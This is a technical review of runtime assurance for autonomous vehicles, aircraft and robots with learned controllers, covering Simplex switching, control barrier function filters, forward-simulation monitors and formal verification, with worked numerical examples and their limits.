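# Runtime assurance and simulation-based monitoring of autonomous systems: what certified approaches claim and what they cannot show

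## What runtime assurance is and why learned controllers need it

Runtime assurance is a control system design that lets an aircraft, vehicle or robot use a controller that nobody has fully verified. A simpler set of components checks the controller's commands while the system runs and overrides them when they would lead to an accident. Engineers use the approach in aircraft, cars, spacecraft, exoskeletons and robot arms, often under other names such as safety filtering, sandboxing or emergency braking. The supervised controller can also be a person. For example, a system on the F-16 fighter takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Much of the recent interest is due to controllers that contain neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written instructions.

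*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), distinguishes four common terms that people often mix up. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation assesses whether the system meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system works as intended. Certification determines whether the system conforms to the standards for its class.

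In commercial aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one per billion flight hours.

### Why conventional certification does not fit a neural network

No test programme can cover a billion flight hours, so the case that aircraft software is safe rests largely on how its developers built it. The main standard for such software is DO-178C. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, summarises the standard as requiring that software implement its requirements "and nothing else". Engineers write the requirements, derive test cases from them, run the tests and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program can do something that nobody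 asked for.

This procedure works poorly for a neural network. The source code is a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and almost any single input runs most of it, so high coverage is almost no evidence that the network behaves correctly. The network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, often millions of numbers set by a training algorithm, and engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. Cofer concluded in 2020 that nothing in a learned component's source code traces back to design intent, and that formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) could not yet make up for this.

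Verification has since advanced somewhat. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that can prove properties of networks of the size used for control and perception. In one case, researchers verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car. But such proofs cover specified sets of inputs and depend on the model, and researchers still cannot completely verify a realistic system with several learned parts.

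Runtime assurance shifts the burden of proof from the network to the architecture around it. In Cofer's account, the network may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues stress that developers can also retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety verification, which gets no harder as the network grows. They warn that the architecture does not remove the need for some confidence in the network. They also advise against using it where a simple controller would do, since every added component costs money, can fail and gives an attacker another way in.

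### The parts, and the path of one command

The high-performance controller, often a learned one, is the primary controller. Its command goes first to a monitor, which judges from sensor data whether the system is about to become unsafe. A switching rule then decides whether the command passes or whether a simpler backup controller takes over. Only the winning command reaches the physical system. If $x$ is the state of the system (its position, speed and so on), $u_{des}$ the command that the primary controller wants and $u_b$ the backup controller's command, then the command that takes effect is

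$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_b & \text{if the monitor finds } u_{des} \text{ unsafe in state } x \\ u_{des} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a cart is moving toward a wall at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. The wall is 11.5 metres away, and the computer issues a new command every tenth of a second. The primary controller's proposed command is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.

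The monitor predicts that this command would leave the cart 10.49 metres from the wall a tenth of a second later, moving at 10.2 metres per second. Stopping from there would take 10.40 metres. The backup controller, which only brakes, could still stop the cart in time, so the switching rule allows the command. In the next cycle the primary controller issues the same command. The monitor now predicts that the cart would be 9.46 metres from the wall, moving at 10.4 metres per second, and stopping would take 10.82 metres. The switching rule discards the command, the backup controller brakes at once, and the cart stops about 9 centimetres from the wall.

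The monitor checks only whether the system can still avoid the wall, not whether accelerating toward it is sensible. The switching rule must also specify when the primary controller regains control, because a poorly designed rule can make the system switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. Some designs replace the hard switch with a safety filter, which changes unsafe commands only as much as needed to make them safe.

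Cofer describes a version built around a real network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground by estimating from camera images where the centreline lies. Separate monitors use GPS, classical image processing and inertial sensors to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The system orders normal speed, slow or halt depending on the predicted distance. To provoke a failure, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Because the engineers had introduced the weakness themselves, the demonstration is better evidence that the parts work together than that the monitors would catch an unforeseen failure.

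### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

The architecture predates the current interest in neural networks, and its original purpose was to make software upgrades safer. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because one faulty upgrade could stop everything. The standard safeguard was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This created what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the change has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

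Their answer, the Simplex architecture, no longer required the redundant controllers to agree. A new controller could behave quite differently from the old one as long as the machinery stayed within its safety limits. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to insert any kind of bug into the control program while it ran. They reported that the bugs never made control worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the same design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

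Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gave the principle its slogan. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) summarises the approach as switching between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with a sorting program. Suppose that engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items without adding or removing any, and check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

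Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command would produce. If the backup controller could not recover from that state, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the command without confirming that it is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

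The name "run time assurance" came later. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of the industry standard of that name, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace its use for this framework to a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Learned controllers are now an ordinary case. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) says that autonomous systems often use Simplex, in which the primary controller may be learned. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data, and lets the learned and safety components cooperate.

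Zheng and colleagues' 2026 research agenda goes further by including foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that serve many different tasks. It gives the primary role to a whole chain of software, in which these models may help with perception, reasoning and planning but do not control the machine directly. The agenda separates capability from authority, so the learned components propose actions but can affect the physical world only while the monitor's conditions hold.

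### The central claim and its conditions

All these versions rest on the claim that if the monitor, the switching rule and the backup controller are correct, the system is safe whatever the primary controller does. Hobbs and colleagues say that an assured mechanism guarantees the safety of the entire system, for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller".

The claim assumes that the system starts in a state from which the backup controller can keep it within every safety limit indefinitely. In each cycle, the switching rule passes the primary controller's command only if the next state would also have this property. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and its manoeuvre preserves the property by definition. The property therefore holds in every later cycle. This argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller picks its commands, so the conclusion is the same whether that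 controller is a neural network, a buggy program or an unconscious pilot.

The claim concerns safety and not usefulness. A monitor that never lets the cart leave its parking space satisfies it perfectly.

The software of the monitor, switch and backup must first be sound. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the same level of assurance as the function they supervise. The architecture therefore saves effort only if these parts are easier to verify than the network, which Cofer raises as an open problem. For a cart and a wall, the monitor is one line of arithmetic, but a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians may itself need a neural network.

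Even flawless software depends on four further conditions.

The model of the physical system must be correct. If the cart's brakes deliver 4.9 metres per second squared instead of the modelled 5, the cart hits the wall at about 1 metre per second. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. For example, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work.

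The estimate of the current state must also be correct. An error of 10 centimetres in the cart's measured position would use up its whole margin. The 1995 report assumed that the relevant states were observable, which is a large assumption for a car in traffic. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the system's internal description of the scene. All later reasoning can then be formally correct but rest on a false description.

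The backup also needs enough time and enough control authority, meaning physical power to change the motion. At 10 metres per second, the cart travels a metre during a one-cycle delay. Brakes, engines and control surfaces all have limits, and a backup manoeuvre that exceeds them cannot be carried out. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore ask for a working monitor and a working backup at every point where the primary controller may operate. Where either is missing, the designers have to develop it or rule out operation there.

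Finally, the list of hazards must be complete, because the monitor enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. The cart's rule keeps it from hitting the wall, but not from being hit by a truck close behind it when it brakes hard. Writing the limits is also difficult, since an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until engineers specify the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the surroundings.

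Designers can add safety margins to absorb small errors of the first three kinds, but margins do not protect against hazards missing from the list. They also make interventions earlier and more frequent.

### Two different uses of simulation

Simulation enters this subject in two places, and the word alone does not show which one an author means. Many monitors run a simulation inside the working system. In every control cycle they start from the latest estimate of the state, calculate how the backup manoeuvre would unfold, and use the answer to pass or block one command. The simulation has to finish within a fraction of a second, and a mistake in it can cause an accident immediately. (Other monitors do without one and compare the state with a region that engineers worked out in advance.)

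The other use comes before deployment, when engineers run the whole system, including the primary controller and the monitor, through many simulated scenarios to see where it fails. The results serve as evidence for an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Simulated tests can also help set the monitor's thresholds, such as how much uncertainty it tolerates before intervening. Zheng and colleagues insist that a threshold found by testing is empirical evidence and not a formal guarantee.

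A test simulator and a monitor that use the same model of the cart share any error in it. If that model assumes the brakes always deliver 5 metres per second squared, every simulated run ends safely, 9 centimetres from the wall. The simulator and monitor agree because they share this assumption, so their agreement is not evidence about the real brakes.

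## Safe sets worked out in advance, and the rules that enforce them

Monitors that check the system's state against a safe region computed in advance offer the strongest guarantee in runtime assurance, because one proof about the region covers every path the model allows. They are also the hardest to extend from simple machines to complicated ones.

### Within the limits but past saving

Engineers usually write a safety limit as a function of the state that must never become negative. For two aircraft that have to stay 30 metres apart, the function is their distance minus 30. The constraint set $C_A$ contains all states that respect every limit at this moment:

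$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every limit } i\}.$$

Hobbs and colleagues explain why a monitor cannot rely on this set alone. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres from the lead aircraft is still in the set, but if it is closing too fast, no turn, climb or descent will prevent a violation.

The safe set $C_S$ leaves such states out. It contains only states from which some allowed control keeps the system within its limits for all future time. To prove this about a set, engineers look for a controller that never lets the system leave it:

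$$x(t_0) \in C_S \implies x(t) \in C_S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0.$$

A set with this property is called forward invariant. Forward invariance depends on both the set and the controller, so a set may be forward invariant under hard braking but not under coasting. The viability kernel is the largest set within the limits that some allowed controller can make forward invariant. From any state outside the kernel, the system will eventually violate the limits under every allowed controller.

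Hobbs and colleagues work out the kernel for a car driving straight at a wall. The wall is at position 0, so the car's position $x_1$ is negative until it gets there. Its speed towards the wall is $x_2$, and the controller chooses an acceleration $u$ between −1 and 1. In metres and seconds, the model is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = u.$$

The only safety limit is $-x_1 \ge 0$. Under full braking, the car needs $x_2^2/2$ metres to stop, and it has $-x_1$ metres left. It can therefore stop in time exactly when $x_2^2/2 \le -x_1$, which rearranges to

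$$h(x) = -2x_1 - x_2^2 \ge 0 \qquad \text{for } x_2 > 0.$$

If the car is standing still or reversing, every position in front of the wall is safe, and $h$ is simply $-x_1$.

The highest safe speed two metres from the wall is 2 metres per second. At 2.1 metres per second the car has not yet broken any limit, but it will hit the wall about a second and a half later even with the brakes fully on.

It remains to show that full braking really keeps the car in the set. While the car moves forward, $h$ changes at the rate

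$$\dot{h} = -2x_2 - 2x_2 u = -2x_2(1+u).$$

With $u = -1$ this is zero, so $h$ stays constant until the stop and cannot become negative. For other systems, Nagumo's theorem lets engineers check only the boundary. Under some smoothness conditions, a set is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any point where $h = 0$.

### Switching at the boundary

The switching rule is the same as for the cart: a command passes only if the next state is in the safe set.

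Suppose the car is at $x_1 = -2$ with a speed of 1.8, so that $h = 0.76$, and the primary controller commands full acceleration. A tenth of a second later the car would be at −1.815 with a speed of 1.9, where $h = 0.02$, so the command passes. A second command for full acceleration would bring $h$ to −0.76, so the backup controller brakes instead, and the car stops one centimetre from the wall.

Some monitors check only the current state. They need a margin $\varepsilon$, and the backup must act as soon as $h \le \varepsilon$. (The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues prints this inequality the other way round, which would brake the car deep inside the safe set and release it at the edge, but the logic in its pseudocode is correct.) The margin must cover the largest possible drop in $h$ before the next check. Under full acceleration, $h$ falls by $4x_2\tau + 2\tau^2$ in a cycle of $\tau$ seconds,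 which is 0.82 for a car moving at 2 metres per second with ten checks a second.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists both methods and adds a third for systems whose next state is uncertain. In the third, the monitor computes all states the system could reach within one step and blocks the command if any lies outside the set.

### Giving control back

After the backup controller has acted, a rule determines when the primary controller may resume control. An unlatched rule returns control as soon as the switching condition clears. A latched rule keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular configuration, or a human operator giving approval. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

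The car example shows what can go wrong with an unlatched rule. The car has stopped one centimetre from the wall, and the primary controller still commands acceleration. The rule allows the first command because the car would still just be able to stop after one cycle of acceleration, but it rejects the next. The car brakes to a stop at the wall and backs off, and then the rule lets it accelerate again. From then on, the car alternates forever between 0.2 seconds of full acceleration and 0.2 seconds of full braking, without ever breaking the safety limit.

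Control engineers call this rapid alternation chatter. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment on board and make the ride unpleasant. A common remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away.

In the original Simplex design, an unsafe command disabled the primary controller until somebody switched it on again by hand. In Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture, the primary controller is a neural network that can regain control automatically. One version of the return rule simulates the network and the machine for a number of steps and returns control only if the network would not trigger another takeover in that time. A simpler version requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary.

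In a test of the simpler version, a simulated rover drives to a target among obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.41 metres of clearance, and the backup controller takes over if the next step would leave less. The network gets control back only when the clearance is at least 0.81 metres. The exact threshold for this return does not matter for safety, because the monitor keeps checking every command afterwards.

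While the backup is in control, the architecture retrains the network. The network keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out. A simulation works out what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have left the safe set. Over 10,000 simulated journeys, the backup took over in 456, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it left the safe set in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it left the safe set in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Ordinary training on three million further samples helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gain may be smaller in unfamiliar surroundings.

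A second case study was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its backup controller can only switch the pump off, and insulin cannot be removed once delivered, so the monitor must reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and without a monitor it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 retraining updates, it did so in none.

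Another of their experiments, on an inverted pendulum, shows that a network trained with a monitor may depend on it completely. In one group of networks, the monitor replaced each unsafe command with a safe one during training, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. These networks produced unsafe commands in every test run once the monitor was removed. Networks that were penalized for the unsafe command itself produced none.

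### Changing the command as little as possible

In each cycle, a safety filter looks for the command nearest to the one that the primary controller wants, among those that keep the system safe:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Here $U$ is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function that the designer chooses, with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition on the right is the barrier condition. It lets $h$ fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where $\alpha(h)$ is large, but only slowly near the boundary. On the boundary $h$ cannot fall at all, so the system cannot cross it. Control theorists call $h$ a control barrier function if this condition can be satisfied everywhere.

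For many machines, the command enters the equations of motion linearly. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in $u$, and the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

For the car, the barrier condition is

$$-2x_2(1+u) + \alpha(-2x_1 - x_2^2) \ge 0.$$

In the same state as before, with $x_1 = -2$, $x_2 = 1.8$ and $h = 0.76$, the simplest choice, $\alpha(h) = h$, turns the condition into $-3.6(1+u) + 0.76 \ge 0$, so the filter permits an acceleration of at most about −0.79. The primary controller commands 1, and the filter replaces it with −0.79, which is fairly hard braking. The switching rule would still have allowed full acceleration here.

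The filter acts earlier and more gradually, and the designer can tune how much earlier. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the acceleration limit would be 1.11, which is more than the engine can deliver, so the filter would not interfere yet. Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on this system. Both kept the car within similar regions, but the filters were slightly more conservative because of the $\alpha$ term.

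A filter is useful only if an acceptable command always exists. For the car, full braking is always acceptable inside the safe set, because $u = -1$ makes $\dot{h}$ zero and $\alpha(h)$ is never negative there. But if an engineer draws the boundary too generously, using $h = -4x_1 - x_2^2$, there may be no acceptable command. Two metres from the wall, at 2.4 metres per second, the condition with $\alpha(h) = h$ requires an acceleration of −1.53 or lower. The car cannot brake that hard, so the quadratic program has no solution.

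Using the safety limit itself as the barrier function is also a mistake. With $h = -x_1$, the rate of change is $-x_2$, which does not contain the command. The condition then restricts the state but not the command, which is what the filter adjusts. The acceleration affects the position only after two integrations, and control theorists have developed higher-order barrier functions for such cases.

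The function $h$ must therefore describe a set that some allowed control can make invariant. Hobbs and colleagues say the key challenge of the method is finding a large set of this kind. They also recommend keeping a backup controller for when the program finds no solution or a disturbance has pushed the system out of the set.

### Finding the set

A few lines of algebra gave the boundary for the car, and physical insight sometimes gives one just as quickly. The rotational energy of a tumbling spacecraft stays constant when its thrusters are off, so the states with less than a given energy form an invariant set. A limit on its speed of rotation would not define an invariant set, because a tumbling body can spin faster without any thrust.

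Most systems need a search, and a common starting point is a Lyapunov function. This is an energy-like quantity that a given controller never allows to increase, so the region where it lies below a fixed level is invariant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. The function

$$V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$$

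changes at the rate $-0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is never positive, and the ellipse $V \le 1$ fits inside the limits. The ellipse covers about 69 per cent of the constraint set. It is a correct safe set but not the largest, and a monitor that uses it will sometimes intervene when it need not.

If the equations of motion are polynomials, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for a suitable function automatically. It looks for polynomials that can be written as sums of squares, which proves that they are never negative. Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation it needs as moderate to high. Hamilton–Jacobi methods lay a grid over the state space and work backwards from the violations to find every state from which no command can prevent one. They can approximate the viability kernel closely even when the equations are not polynomials.

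With 100 grid points for each variable, every added variable multiplies the work by a hundred. The car needs 10,000 points, but a satellite with three position and three velocity variables needs a trillion. The other methods avoid the grid but tend to find sets much smaller than the largest safe set, or they need special conditions such as linear equations. Engineers also have to recompute the safe set when the surroundings change the constraint set, for example when a new obstacle appears. For complex machines, designers therefore often simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation instead of computing a safe set in advance.

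### Learned barrier functions and checks during operation

Another response is to train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. The network should give non-negative values on all starting states and negative values on all unsafe ones, and satisfy the barrier condition wherever its value is non-negative. Training does not guarantee any of these conditions, so a second program, the verifier, searches for states that violate them. The learner adds these states to its training data and retrains the network until the verifier finds no more or time runs out.

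Verification soon becomes slow as networks grow. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, ran a recent verification tool on barrier functions for a satellite approaching another satellite. A network with two layers of 8 neurons took 50 seconds, and one with four layers of 8 took 253 seconds. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, still tiny by current standards, the tool had not produced a result after two hours. Faster verification is an active research topic. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds on what a network can compute, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using a neural-network verifier in control.

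Henzinger and colleagues propose verifying only the part of the state space that the system is about to enter. Their monitor needs a model of the system and limits on the controller's commands, but not access to the controller's internals. It uses the model and limits to calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time, then checks the barrier function's conditions in that region. Because the networks they use are piecewise linear, the region divides into pieces on which the check is a set of linear inequalities. If the check fails on any piece, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

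A positive verdict provably guarantees that the conditions hold along the system's path for the chosen time ahead, provided each check finishes before the next observation arrives. The check must also cover two observation intervals beyond the chosen time, because one interval passes during the computation and another before the next verdict.

In simulation, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds, and the satellite's controller issues a command every 100 milliseconds. The number of warnings depended heavily on how far the monitor looked ahead. For one network that the offline verifier had rejected, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated flights with a lookahead of 4 seconds and in 181 with a lookahead of 20 seconds. A faulty barrier function can still be valid along the path a satellite actually takes, so the results with the short lookahead were not wrong. But the guarantee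 covers only the lookahead period. Henzinger and colleagues also concede that if the satellite is already close to leaving the safe set, the fail-safe response may come too late.

Random disturbances make such checks harder. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which the certificate, the function that serves as the proof, has to decrease only on average. One example is a robot on a slope that moves forward one centimetre with a probability of three quarters and otherwise slips back one centimetre. It gains half a centimetre per step on average, and a single slip is not evidence that anything has changed. But if the real slope is steeper than the modelled one, slips become more frequent and the proof no longer applies.

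The monitor detects an invalid certificate by betting against it. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, at each step, stakes part of it on the certificate's value changing in the wrong direction. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make a profit on average, so persistent profits are evidence that it is invalid. If the monitor raises the alarm when its money has grown twentyfold, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long it runs.

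Missed detections have no such general limit. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the monitor will probably detect a violation that lasts long enough, but the time needed grows with the inverse square of the violation's size. In one simulated test, weakening a controller's response by 5 per cent broke the certificate's condition at every step, but each version of the monitor detected the violation in fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened the response by 20 per cent, every version detected it in every run. Across 18 control tests, the best version raised an alarm in an average of 84 per cent of runs, and the simplest in 30 per cent.

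Detection was also slow. In a simulated building that lost 8 per cent more heat than expected, the best monitor typically needed about 3,000 observations to detect the difference, which would take five minutes at ten observations a second. That is too slow to keep a car from hitting a wall, but such a monitor could alert an operator that the model behind the safety proof no longer fits.

### Rules about modes and timing

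A safe set describes which states are acceptable, but some requirements also concern the order and timing of commands. Engineers can express these requirements as a hybrid automaton, a diagram of operating modes such as accelerating, cruising and braking. Each mode has its own equations of motion and conditions for staying in it, and each transition between modes has a condition too.

In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) use such an automaton to edit a controller's commands. Their enforcer can suppress a command, delay it or insert one of its own. It can also act between the controller's regular commands when the system would otherwise break a condition before the next command arrives.

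The demonstration used a simulated cruise control that must keep a car more than 10 metres behind the one in front. The faulty controller issues a command to accelerate after one second, when the gap is just under 100 metres, and the enforcer delays the command by 0.29 seconds until the gap is large enough. At 5.22 seconds the enforcer inserts a command to stop accelerating. It suppresses another acceleration command at 9 seconds and starts slowing the car at 10.67 seconds. On average, the enforcer responded in under 5 milliseconds.

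The enforcer is sound only if an acceptable command is available whenever it has to intervene, as is the safety filter. Sarwar and colleagues state this requirement as a formal condition on the automaton, but their definition also counts a do-nothing command that is always available, so, read literally, every automaton satisfies the condition. It is useful only if it requires a command that changes something. Their method also has to predict which states the automaton can reach, which is solvable only for certain classes of automata with fairly simple equations.

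### What NASA's theorem prover checked

Researchers at NASA have checked the general argument for Simplex with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Slagel, White and colleagues presented the framework in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* at an avionics conference in 2024 and applied it to three examples with uncrewed aircraft. They describe the system as a hybrid program, which combines computer instructions with equations of motion.

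Let $S$ be the safety property, and let $M$ be the condition under which the monitor leaves the primary controller in charge. The monitor checks $M$ at least once every $\tau$ seconds. The designer also chooses a handover condition $G$, which describes the states that the backup controller can cope with. The theorem states that $S$ holds in every possible run of the system if three premises are true:

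- At the start, $S$ holds, and so does either $M$ or $G$.
- If the primary controller runs under the monitor from any state where $S$ holds, $S$ continues to hold, and $G$ holds whenever $M$ does not.
- If the backup controller starts in a state where $G$ holds, $S$ continues to hold however long it runs.

The car fits this pattern if both $S$ and $G$ are the condition $h \ge 0$, and $M$ is the condition that $h$ is above the margin. The first premise then requires the car to start in the safe set. The second holds if the margin is large enough to cover one interval between checks, and the third holds because $h$ does not decrease under full braking.

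The theorem prover has checked that the conclusion follows from the premises, but engineers still have to prove the premises for each new system, which is most of the work. Because of the second premise, they also cannot treat the primary controller entirely as a black box. The proof requires a bound on how far the controller can move the aircraft between two checks. All three examples assume a maximum speed.

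In one of them, a drone meets another aircraft head-on in a narrow corridor, and its backup manoeuvre is to move sideways. The two must stay more than a distance $D$ apart, either along the corridor or across it. If $A$ is the sideways acceleration, the drone needs $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds to move aside. Meanwhile the aircraft approach each other at up to $2V_{max}$. The primary controller may therefore stay in charge only while the gap ahead is larger than

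$$D + 2V_{max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2D/A}\right).$$

With a required separation of 50 metres, a top speed of 20 metres per second, a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a check every half second, the gap must be more than 270 metres. Each extra tenth of a second between checks adds 4 metres to the required gap. Designers can use the proof to work out how often the monitor has to run.

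In another example, an aircraft must stay inside a circular area. The primary controller may fly it in the inner part. In a ring around the edge, the backup controller takes over and turns the aircraft back towards the centre. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly between two checks plus the diameter of its turn.

Slagel and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in which the primary controller can regain control, with a fourth premise that the backup hands over only when $M$ holds. A separate theorem shows that some run returns the system to a state where $M$ holds, but not that every run does. The safety guarantee is therefore stronger than the guarantee that the mission can continue.

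### A proof about a model

All of these results are theorems about equations. The drone's proof assumes the other aircraft flies straight down the corridor, and the cruise-control example assumes the car in front keeps a steady 50 kilometres per hour. If that car brakes hard, the assumption fails and the enforcer's guarantee does not apply.

Engineers also have to turn the inequality into code, and a proof about the equations does not show that the onboard software is correct. A reversed sign like the one in the tutorial would defeat a monitor even if its mathematics were correct. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can verify either the algorithm or the actual program. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* covers the design but not the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

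Designers can allow for some error in the model by adding a disturbance of limited size and requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within the limit. Suppose that wind or a slope can push the car towards the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.1 metres per second squared. The brakes can then guarantee a deceleration of only 0.9, and the boundary moves to $-1.8x_1 - x_2^2 = 0$. Two metres from the wall, the highest safe speed drops from 2 to about 1.90 metres per second. The proof now covers every push up to 0.1, whether steady or changing, but not a push of 0.2. Only measurements of the real car and road can show whether a push that large will occur.

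## Monitors that simulate an escape manoeuvre while the system runs

In every control cycle, a forward-simulation monitor simulates the backup controller's escape manoeuvre and permits the primary controller's command only if the escape would still work afterwards. It needs no precomputed safe set, so a new obstacle changes only the input to the next simulation. However, the guarantee depends on how well a quick onboard simulation predicts the real manoeuvre.

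During flight, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system simulates a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It takes over from the pilot when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain in its digital map.

### The algorithm

Let $F$ be the model that gives the next state for a state and a command, $C_A$ the constraint set and $C_b$ the backup set, where the escape must end. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that amounts to four steps per cycle:

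1. Predict the next state under the proposed command: $x'_0 = F(x, u_{des})$.
2. Simulate the backup controller from there for $N$ steps: $x'_{i+1} = F(x'_i, u_b(x'_i))$.
3. Check that $x'_0, \dots, x'_{N-1}$ all lie in $C_A$ and that $x'_N$ lies in $C_b$.
4. If so, permit $u_{des}$. Otherwise apply $u_b(x)$.

The states from which the simulated escape passes step 3 form a safe set, but nobody computes the whole set. The monitor only checks whether a particular state belongs to it.

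A simulation of a few seconds can imply safety for all time because it must end inside the backup set. This set is forward invariant under the backup controller, so once the system is inside, the controller can keep it there indefinitely without violating any limit.

The guarantee carries over from one cycle to the next by the argument behind all runtime assurance, which requires that the backup manoeuvre lead only to states that pass the check. This holds because, after one step of a manoeuvre that has passed, the remaining $N-1$ steps still respect the limits and end in the backup set, and one further step stays inside that set.

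Without the end condition, the check shows only that the next few seconds are safe. Hobbs and colleagues omit this condition in one example, where two vehicles avoid each other over a ten-second horizon, and they claim only finite-time safety.

Designers can also give the monitor several escape manoeuvres and permit a command as long as at least one of them works. A system that prevents mid-air collisions between fighters considers nine. One popular rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works, then fly it just before it is too late. This keeps needless interventions rare.

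A related design, the predictive safety filter, solves an optimisation problem in every cycle to find a feasible escape, rather than using one fixed in advance. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats the forward-simulation monitor as a variant of this filter that simulates a fixed backup instead. In the filter, too, the set where the escape ends can be small and simple, because planning during operation enlarges the region that the system may use.

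### Where an escape can end

Small invariant sets are much easier to find than large ones, and engineers often know one from experience. For example, a car can stop in a safe place, and so can a drone that can hover or land. A fixed-wing aircraft can fly a loiter circle clear of terrain and traffic.

A spacecraft can follow a closed ellipse around a nearby satellite without using its thrusters. It does so when its relative velocities are $\tfrac{n}{2}x_2$ and $-2nx_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are its position coordinates relative to the satellite and $n$ is the satellite's orbital rate in radians per second. The backup set consists of all such ellipses that stay far enough from the satellite.

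Here too, "safe indefinitely" covers only the hazards that somebody listed. A circling aircraft burns fuel, for example, whereas the coasting orbit needs none.

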